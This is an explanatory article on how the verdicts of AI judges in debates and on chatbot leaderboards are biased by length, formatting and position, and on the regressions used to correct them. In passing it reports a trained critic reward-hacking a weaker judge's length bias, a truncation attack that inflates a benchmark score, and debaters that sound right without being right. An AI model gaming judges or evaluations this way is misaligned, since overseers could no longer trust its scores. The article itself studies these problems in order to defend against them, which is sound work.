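# Statistical control of style and length when AI models judge competing arguments

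## AI debates, model judges and the influence of presentation

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone. Two language models defend opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and picks an answer. The judge can be a person or, far more cheaply, another language model, known as an LLM judge. Its verdict is either a choice between the two arguments or the probability it gives to one of them. Developers can use verdicts to decide which answer to trust, or as the reward when they train the debating models. The verdict should depend on what the arguments establish, but in practice it also depends on their length and formatting. The statistical corrections for this come from public leaderboards that rank chatbots by comparing their answers.

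### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true thing. In one example, the agents debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to survey every fact about both places, because each agent has a reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case, which narrows the debate to something the judge can assess. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in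 some settings and fail in others.

Researchers test whether an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, which they meant as a worst case of training on human approval, where a model may learn to sound right without being right. Judges answered questions about short stories they had not read, using arguments from people who had, most of them university debaters. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference disappeared. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found an advantage for debate again on the same kind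 of question, using better-optimised model debaters. LLM judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, and human judges 88% and 78%.

In those experiments the judge could not see the story, so some of the benefit may have come from the quotations that debaters took from it. Results are less consistent when the judge sees everything. On programming and logic problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate beat consultancy for three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge and made no difference for the other two. Their consultant defended an answer it had produced itself, which is a fairer comparison for debate than a consultant told to defend a false answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested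 lay people on unfamiliar science and technology. Consultancy did not raise their accuracy, but debate raised it from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

Much therefore depends on the judge, and a judge who cannot check a claim directly must rely mostly on the two debaters' words.

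### Win rates, log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model

A judge who reads two arguments and picks one is making a pairwise comparison. The simplest summary of many such comparisons is the win rate, the share that a given debater wins. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, Khan and colleagues have their debaters argue each question twice, trading sides, and average the win rate over both assignments.

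A ten-point rise in a debater's win rate is a bigger improvement from 89% to 99%, where losses fall from eleven in a hundred to one, than from 50% to 60%. Statisticians therefore prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. An even chance has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has log-odds of 1, and an 88% chance has log-odds of 2. The loser's log-odds are the winner's with a minus sign. Adding or subtracting effects on this scale never produces a probability above 100%.

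The Bradley-Terry model uses log-odds to turn a pile of verdicts into one strength per competitor. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to the 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry that gave it its name. If competitor i has strength β_i, then

log-odds(i beats j) = β_i − β_j

or, as a probability, e^(β_i − β_j) / (1 + e^(β_i − β_j)). Take a strength gap of 1.0. Since e is about 2.718, the stronger side wins with probability 2.718/3.718, which is 73%. Only gaps matter, because adding the same number to every strength changes no prediction. The model also makes predictions that can fail. If A stands 1.0 above B, and B stands 1.0 above C, then A should beat C 88% of the time, and a judge who is swayed by different things in different pairings may not oblige. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, expresses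 the same gaps in other units: 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so a strength gap of 1.0 is about 174 points.

The competitors can be individual arguments or debaters, whose strengths are pooled over many debates. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) ranked 1,271 individual arguments on 20 topics using language models' pairwise choices. These rankings agreed only moderately with rankings based on human choices.

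### Merit and presentation

Yan calls β the "merit parameter", a common usage in statistics. The name can mislead in debates because β measures whatever wins comparisons, so a debater who wins by writing twice as much also gets a high β. Here, merit should mean only what an argument contributes to showing that its answer is correct, apart from how the debater presents it. Presentation covers everything about the delivery, such as the number of words, the bold type, the firmness of the phrasing and the argument's place in the judge's prompt. An argument for a wrong answer can still have some merit, since genuine evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion.

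People disagree about where merit ends and presentation begins. The theory of argument that Ocampo and colleagues draw on distinguishes logical quality (whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient), rhetorical quality (whether the argument persuades its audience) and dialectical quality (whether it helps to resolve the disagreement, for instance by answering objections). Clarity and arrangement fall under rhetorical quality. But a judge who cannot follow a proof learns nothing from it, so a clear order of steps could reasonably count as part of the proof's merit.

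Length is even harder to control for. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about detective stories and then rewrote one side to exploit weaknesses in human judgment, in some cases by making it wordier. To make an argument wordier, they had to add another supporting reason, so it is unclear whether the result is better presented or a better argument. Anyone who adjusts verdicts for length is taking a position on that question, perhaps without realizing it.

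### What sways a judge

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer text regardless of its content. Formatting bias is a preference for text with headings, lists and bold type over the same content in plain prose. A judge may also take a confident tone as a sign that the speaker is right. Position bias is a preference for the text that comes first in the prompt, or for the one that comes second.

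Formatting alone can strongly affect a model judge's verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown (the markup behind headings and bold type) and one in plain prose. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators judged thirty of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, which suggests that four of the five models prefer markdown much more strongly than people do, though the sample is small.

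When Soumik compared answers with versions inflated to nearly three times their length, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the inflated version (a score of +0.44) and Claude Sonnet 4 mildly favoured the short one (−0.12). *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reported correlations between verdicts and differences in length of less than 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested. That study used ordinary chatbot answers and a single set of judging instructions, while Soumik built pairs to isolate the effect of length. Both results can be true, because a judge can show almost no length bias on ordinary answers and still show it on pairs built to detect it.

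What makes an answer longer also seems to matter. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in equal-content tests, GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate answer but penalised obvious filler, so it rewarded text that looked substantive. In the paper's main benchmark, the elaborations were empty clauses written to sound authoritative. The measured effect there combines length with confident tone, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

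These three studies tested answers to questions, and the results may differ for opposing arguments in a debate. Khan and colleagues studied debates and found that LLM judges favoured longer arguments there too, even when the arguments were worse. Presentation also affected human judges in a study by Liu and colleagues, where the side with the rewritten argument gained 8.6 percentage points among 369 participants, whether it argued that the real culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty. However, the researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of rewrites in general. Xu and colleagues also found that the preference for elaboration was strong in inexpensive judge models and absent in the most capable ones. This offers little reassurance for debate, because the method deliberately uses a weaker judge to assess stronger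 debaters.

### Why judging in both orders removes position bias and leaves length

Position bias varies widely between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts in 76% of cases for Llama3-8B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B chose one of them about 69% of the time. Asking the same question again does not reveal the bias, since Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts very reliably. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

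The remedy is to judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Sport has the same problem and the same solution. A home team has an advantage, which Yan writes as an extra term added to the difference in strengths, and a return fixture hands that advantage to the other side. Suppose a short argument is somewhat better than its long rival, worth +0.4 in log-odds. The rival's length costs it 0.9, and the judge gives whichever argument comes first a bonus of 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

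| Order | Merit | Length | Position | Total log-odds | Chance that the short argument wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short argument first | +0.4 | −0.9 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 52% |
| Short argument second | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Average of the two | +0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |

The position term changes sign between the first two rows, so it cancels in the average. The length term is the same in both rows, because the long argument is equally long in either position. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that, given both orders, half the difference between the two log-odds is the effect of position, and their average is the judge's preference between the texts. That preference still includes the effects of length and any other feature of the texts themselves, so in the example the judge still favours the worse argument after position bias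 is removed.

The bonus for position cancels only if it is equally large in both orders and the arguments make sense either way round. Khan and colleagues had their debaters write each round simultaneously, so they could swap the two sides in the transcript. If the second speaker has replied to the first, reversing the printed order makes the exchange nonsensical, so a fair test requires holding the debate again with the other side opening. Many judges return only a choice and no probability. In that case, Soumik keeps the verdict if it is the same in both orders and otherwise records a tie.

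### Limiting the arguments or correcting the verdicts

Experimenters can easily control for order by reversing it, but they can't swap the debaters' word counts without changing the arguments. That leaves two kinds of remedy for differences in length.

Length can be controlled before judging by limiting how much debaters may write. Khan and colleagues capped each argument at 150 words. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to criticise solutions to mathematics problems for a weaker judge. Without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from explaining some points as fully as the judge might have needed.

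The other family of methods leaves the arguments unchanged and corrects the verdicts afterwards. Chatbot leaderboards do this by adding measured differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model as extra terms, estimating the effect of each on the log-odds, and subtracting it. In the example above, removing the −0.9 for length would raise the short argument's chance of winning from 38% to 60%. The subtraction is easy once the −0.9 is known, but it has to be estimated from verdicts that reflect only the total log-odds.

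## How leaderboards adjust for length and formatting

A regression can estimate the effect of length because the same competitors meet many times, with varying gaps in length. Suppose a chatbot beats a rival 35% of the time when their answers are equally long, and 50% of the time when its own answer is 200 words longer. In log-odds, those win rates are −0.62 and 0, so the extra 200 words seem to add 0.62. An analyst who trusts this estimate can subtract the length effect from any comparison where the lengths differ. AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, and Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, both adopted versions of this idea in 2024.

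### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions of the kind people give chatbots. The chatbot under test and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers and gives the probability that the tested chatbot's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval randomised the order of the answers but did not adjust for length, because people in its data also favoured longer answers. After it became a public leaderboard, it became clear that a model could raise its score a great deal just by writing more.

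Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Their first step is to fit a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference as a sum of terms on the log-odds scale. For a tested model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, it reads

log-odds(m beats b on x) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

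The first term is a difference in strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The last term adjusts for the instruction x, where γ_x is how difficult x is for the baseline and the ψ values are how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty. For example, if the baseline were much better at coding than at anything else, a rival would do worse than usual on coding instructions. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

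The middle term accounts for length. In it, d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is the style coefficient for length. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 when the lengths are equal. It reaches 0.76 when the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer and 0.96 when it is two longer, so the first standard deviation of extra length has a much larger effect than the second. Dubois and colleagues expected diminishing returns of this kind.

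The second step is to set the length term to zero, recompute the probability for each instruction and average the results. Suppose the model term is −0.5, the instruction term is −0.2 and φ is 0.8. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The total is then −0.09, which gives the model a 48% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.7 and the chance drops to 33%. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, length would add 0.77, only 0.16 more.

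The formula preserves two properties that any win rate should have. The first is identity, which means that a model compared with itself should score 50%. This holds because the strengths cancel, the lengths are equal and the instruction term vanishes, so the log-odds are 0. The second is symmetry, which means that if the model beats the baseline 48% of the time, the baseline should beat the model 52% of the time. This holds because swapping the competitors reverses the sign of every term, including the length term, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Any further term would preserve both properties as long as it also changes sign when the competitors are swapped and equals zero when the two answers don't differ.

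Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction with a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard. They then hold those difficulties fixed and fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model. They do this so that adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. As a result, each model has its own length coefficient, which depends on how the judge's preference varies with length across that model's 805 comparisons. A developer who controls a model's answers can therefore influence the coefficient used to adjust its score.

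### What the adjustment changed

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a developer could manipulate the score. They gave several models two extra instructions, one asking for as much detail as possible and the other for the shortest answer that contained all the necessary information. The table gives win rates in percent against the baseline's ordinary answers.

| Model | Raw: verbose | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Adjusted: verbose | Adjusted: standard | Adjusted: concise |
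|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

Changing one sentence in the prompt moved the baseline model's raw score from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its adjusted score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across the models, the adjustment reduced the variation due to these prompts from about 25% of the average score to 10%.

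The adjustment worked much better for some models than for others. Mixtral's adjusted scores barely changed with verbosity. Claude 2.1 still benefited from being verbose. The gap between its concise and verbose scores shrank from 1.16 to 0.67 in log-odds, while the baseline's shrank from 1.80 to 0.39. For Alpaca 7B, the weakest model, the gap did not shrink at all. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out useful material, and a length correction should not give it credit for what it omitted. Win rates alone can't separate this difference in quality from leftover bias.

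On the leaderboard, models with short answers rose. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. An open model from the company Snorkel, with answers about a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Open models that developers had tuned on human or model preferences fell the most, which fits the suspicion that some of them had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

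Dubois and colleagues also compared the new ranking with Chatbot Arena, which they treated as the best available record of human preferences. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the Spearman correlation (a measure of how closely two rankings agree, with 1 for identical order) rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging, but with so few models the increase falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The increase is evidence that GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts had depended on length in a way that people's did not, and that the adjustment brought the two closer together. It is weaker evidence that the adjustment removed length bias. Arena's voters also like long answers, and its scores at the time were not corrected for that, so a ranking unaffected by length might have agreed with Arena less.

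### Two simpler corrections and the truncation attack

Users of AlpacaEval had proposed other remedies. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one from comparisons where the tested model's answer is longer and one from those where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues compared all of them on agreement with Arena, sensitivity to the concise and verbose prompts, and how many percentage points a cheating developer could gain.

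| Measure | Correlation with Arena | Variation across prompts | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-normalised version works surprisingly well for such a crude method, and it is harder to game than the regression. Its drawback is that its scores are not true win rates, because two competitors' scores against each other need not add up to 100%. The weakness of length balancing is that much of a model's score can depend on a few instructions. If a model's answer is longer on 790 of the 805 instructions, half of its score depends on the other 15.

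The cheating in the last column is a truncation attack. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The resulting answers were nearly worthless as a set, with a raw win rate of 3.7%, but the plain regression gave them an adjusted win rate of 25.9%, about the same as Claude 2.1's with complete answers.

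An invented example shows how this happens. The attacker keeps the 10 best of 100 answers intact, which win 80% of the time, and truncates the other 90, which win 1% of the time. The raw win rate is 8.9%. In the regression, the length feature is close to 0 for the intact answers and close to −1 for the truncated ones. Leaving the instruction term aside, the best fit has a model term of 1.39, which corresponds to the 80% win rate, and a length coefficient of about 6, which lowers the predicted win rate for truncated answers to 1%. Because almost all the losses are among the truncated answers, the regression attributes them to length. Setting the length term to zero then predicts an 80% win rate on all 100 instructions. That prediction extrapolates from the ten best answers to the other ninety instructions, where nobody knows how full-length answers would have done.

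The same trick distorts the length-balanced measure even more, probably because the few intact answers that are longer than the baseline's form their own group, which counts for half the score.

The defence is regularisation, which penalises large coefficients during fitting. A mild penalty on φ discourages a coefficient as large as 6, so the fit accounts for more of the losses by lowering the model's strength. This cut the cheater's score from 25.9% to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and made no noticeable difference to the scores of honest entries. A debater could also benefit unintentionally. If it wrote full arguments when its case was strong and a single line when its case was weak, an unpenalised regression of this kind would give it the same undeserved boost.

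### Arena's style control

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them. The site then turns the votes into Bradley-Terry strengths. By the summer of 2024 some of the rankings looked odd to regular users, who wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini stood so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post from the organisation that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds four style features to the Bradley-Terry regression:

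log-odds(i beats j) = β_i − β_j + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4

Here z_1 is the difference in length between the two answers, in tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). The other three are the differences in the number of markdown headers, bold phrases and lists. The regression estimates the strengths β and the style coefficients γ together, and the adjusted leaderboard ranks the models by β alone. This ranking estimates which model would win if the two answers did not differ in any of the four features.

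Each feature is a relative difference, calculated by subtracting the second answer's count from the first's and dividing by their sum. LMSYS explains that a 20-token difference is negligible between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but makes a 40-token answer twice as long as a 20-token one. Dividing by the sum gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two pairs alike because it divides every difference by the same standard deviation. However, small counts can produce large relative differences. One bold phrase against none gives (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1, the largest possible value, and so does thirty against none.

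After a further rescaling to make the features comparable, the coefficients came out as follows.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. A coefficient of 0.249 means that one unit of rescaled length difference turns an even match into a 56% chance for the longer answer, while one unit of difference in bold type gives the answer with more bold a 50.5% chance. In the second row, where length is missing from the regression, the coefficient for lists more than triples, presumably because answers with many lists tend to be long and the list count then stands in for length. The size of a style coefficient therefore depends on which other features the analyst included.

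The effect on the overall ranking was large for some models:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had ranked as high as they did partly because of the length and formatting of their answers. The Claude models gained after the adjustment, and on a subset of hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to share first place, while GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS also names Llama 3.1 405B as a big winner, but the model stayed sixth overall and only moved from fourth to third on hard prompts. The ranks exaggerate some of these changes because several models can share a place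 when the data do not clearly separate them, so in a crowded part of the table a small drop in strength can lower a model by many places.

Controlling for formatting alone lifts Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling for length alone lifts it only two, even though length matters much more than formatting. One reason is that when the regression leaves out length, the formatting coefficients absorb some of its effect. The other is that a model's correction is the coefficient multiplied by how much the model's style differs from its opponents'. A model that writes answers of average length in unusually plain text will therefore gain little from a large length coefficient and quite a lot from a smaller formatting one. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two corrections offset each other, so its rank is unchanged when the regression includes all four features.

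Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena applies the same γ to every model and estimates it from everyone's votes. This assumes that voters penalise brevity equally whichever model is being brief, which may be false. But it should make the truncation attack far less effective, because one model's truncated answers can hardly change a coefficient based on the whole site's votes. Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, while LMSYS describes it as a confounder, and this difference affects what the adjusted numbers mean.

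LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, because nobody assigned lengths to answers at random. Explaining a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better, and a regression that includes only the token count can attribute the improvement to length. The group hoped to run randomised trials to settle such cases.

### Leaderboard practice in 2025 and 2026

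The people behind Chatbot Arena have since left LMSYS and formed a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. The style-controlled ranking, originally an alternative view, is now the default. The switch had evidently happened by August 2025, because an entry from that month in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* makes an exception for the search leaderboard. The company had noticed that style affected votes on search-based answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it set that leaderboard to show plain Bradley-Terry scores by default while it studied the matter. This was a sensible precaution, because style coefficients describe how particular judges behave on a particular kind of question and may not carry over to another.

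In 2026 Arena released the ranking history for ten competitions, which it calls arenas. Four of them (text, vision, search and documents) had rankings both with and without style control. The code, image and video leaderboards had only unadjusted rankings. Counting headers and words makes no sense for a picture, but the reason for leaving code unadjusted is less obvious, since a web page built by a model can look better than it works.

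The basic features seem to have changed little since 2024. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations in July 2025, supplied token and markdown counts for style control and found the coefficients fairly stable over time. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a separate experiment, added each answer's emoji count and emotional tone. LMArena produces its own style-controlled rankings with *Arena-Rank*, an open-source package that fits the Bradley-Terry model with any extra features the user provides.

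Arena has also begun to add regression terms for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it started turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into surprise contests, in which two randomly chosen models answer the user's next message. The resulting votes showed two new biases: users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured a model from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena reported in May 2026 that it had added a term for each bias to the regressions for its text, vision, search and document rankings, to keep these advantages out of the models' estimated strengths. The terms work like the home-advantage term in sports rankings. AI debates in which the second speaker replies to the first could use a similar term. Given enough debates in which each debater sometimes speaks first, a regression can estimate the advantage of speaking first and remove it.

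Adjusting for length and formatting doesn't protect a leaderboard from other kinds of manipulation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies testing models privately on Arena and reporting scores selectively. It also describes large differences in how much Arena data each developer could obtain and then use to tune its models. Both can distort a ranking even if style doesn't influence voters.

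Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and evaluating models, launched a competing leaderboard in September 2025. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the voters are users of the company's own chat application, which occasionally interrupts a conversation and offers two answers to compare, one from the model the user was already talking to and one from a challenger. The regression therefore includes a term for being the current model and another for any general advantage of one side. It also has three style features: the differences in token count, number of markdown elements and loading time.

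In the raw votes, longer answers won more often. The first answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the second, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (Users could also declare a tie.) These percentages also reflect other differences between long-winded and terse models, so Scale needs the regression to separate out the effect of length. The ranks below show the effect of each feature alone and of all three together.

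| Model | Unadjusted rank | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when the regression controlled for length. By contrast, OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth place to fifth when the regression controlled for markdown alone. It often returned plain text through the interface Scale used, while other models' markdown appeared as formatted headings and lists, so the correction removed a handicap that came partly from Scale's setup. With all three features included, however, o3 was back in ninth place.

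Loading time is the strangest of the three features, because users preferred slower answers. Scale AI suspects that people unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of more careful work, but says some unmeasured factor could also explain the pattern. An obvious candidate is the extra reasoning done by "thinking" models, which are among the slow ones and work through a problem at length before they answer. Scale found that the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, so a long wait is partly a sign of real effort that sometimes produces a better answer. When loading time was the only feature in the regression, adjusting for it dropped the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 five places, and the adjustment may have removed some credit for better answers.

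## What an adjusted verdict on an argument means

A leaderboard rates a model on thousands of answers, so an error about any one of them hardly matters, but a debate is meant to settle a single question. Anyone who adjusts a debate's verdict must first choose the estimand, the exact quantity that the calculation aims to estimate. A debate has at least four possible estimands, and an adjustment that suits one can be wrong for another.

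### Ratings, verdicts, accuracy and the advantage of truth

A debater's rating is the estimand closest to what a leaderboard measures. It summarises how often the debater wins across many questions, whichever side it defends. If every debater argues both sides of every question, a high rating shows only that the judge finds that debater persuasive.

The verdict in one debate concerns a single question and two particular arguments. Someone needs it to decide which answer to accept, and the debaters' past records are at most background information.

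The accuracy of the whole procedure is the share of questions the judge answers correctly after the debate. It depends on the judge as well as the debaters. A capable judge may already know most of the answers, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the study by Carro and colleagues, and high accuracy is then not evidence that the debate helped.

The last estimand is the advantage of arguing for the truth, meaning how much better a debater does with the correct answer than with the wrong one. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that this matters more than accuracy because it measures a model's incentive to be honest. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which side to argue on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct answer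 over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would look very accurate. But the judge would believe a wrong answer just as readily, so the advantage of arguing for the truth would be zero.

The measured advantage is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer when the AI defends it, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer when the AI defends that. If those probabilities are 80% and 60%, the advantage is 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 100%, because they come from different conversations.

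### One regression for all four

One regression can hold all four estimands. The version below is a construction for this explanation and not a published model, though the literature already uses its parts separately. If A and B defend opposing answers to a question,

log-odds(A wins) = (β_A − β_B) + d·t + g·z + k

The difference β_A − β_B is the gap in strength between the debaters. The variable t is +1 if A's answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong, so d is the advantage of arguing for the truth. The style difference z is A's word count minus B's, divided by the sum of the two counts, as on Arena, and g is its coefficient. The position effect k is positive when A has the favoured position and negative when B has it.

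*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar regression for comparing chatbots, with terms for strength, position and a judge's affinity for particular models. That regression has no counterpart to d·t. Two chatbots can both answer a prompt correctly, whereas here exactly one debater is right.

Two published measures of the advantage of truth reduce to d in simple cases. Khan and colleagues give each debater two Elo ratings, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong answer. If d is the same for every debater, the gap between the two ratings is d in Elo units, with about 174 points for each 1.0 of d. The measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose equals d when two copies of a model write simultaneously and at equal length, and the effect of position cancels. The judge then sees the same transcript whichever copy counts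 as honest, so its probabilities for the correct and wrong answers add up to 100%, and the difference between their logarithms is the log-odds of the correct answer.

When a model debates itself, β_A and β_B are equal, so the debater gap is zero. Suppose d is 0.8, the arguments are equally long and the effects of position cancel out. The table compares two copies of one model with a mismatched pair in which A is stronger than B by 1.0.

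| Who defends the correct answer | Log-odds that the correct answer wins | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A, the stronger debater | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | 86% |
| B, the weaker debater | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 | 45% |
| One of two identical copies | 0.8 | 69% |

With the mismatched pair, the wrong answer is more likely to win whenever the stronger debater defends it. This is a good reason to measure accuracy with copies of the same model, as Khan and colleagues do. Carro and colleagues also did this when they had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. Copies can still write arguments of different lengths, so g·z remains.

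A single value of d is an approximation, because the advantage of truth must vary between questions, and Khan and colleagues found that it grew as debaters became more persuasive. Position can matter more than truth. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two sides were otherwise evenly matched, those figures imply a d of only 0.08 and a position effect of 0.45. However, the study used four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two and second in the other two, so differences between the stories may explain some of the apparent position effect.

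### Adjusting one verdict

Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, debate, and A writes 300 words while B writes 100. Then z = (300 − 100)/(300 + 100) = 0.5. The judge reads the debate in both orders and on average gives A a 69% chance, which is 0.8 in log-odds. If g is 1.2, length contributed 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Subtracting that leaves 0.2, so the adjusted verdict is 55% for A. If g is 2, length contributed 1.0, which leaves −0.2. A's chance is then 45%, so the adjusted verdict favors B.

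The subtraction starts from the judge's own log-odds rather than the regression's prediction, which AlpacaEval uses, because nobody knows t in a real debate. Without t, and with the length term set to zero, the regression would predict 50% for two copies on every question. Everything that distinguishes this debate from others, such as a telling piece of evidence, is in the judge's verdict.

The 55% is an estimate of how confident the judge would be in A if both arguments were the same length. It isn't the probability that A is right, which also depends on how well the judge's confidence matches how often it has been right.

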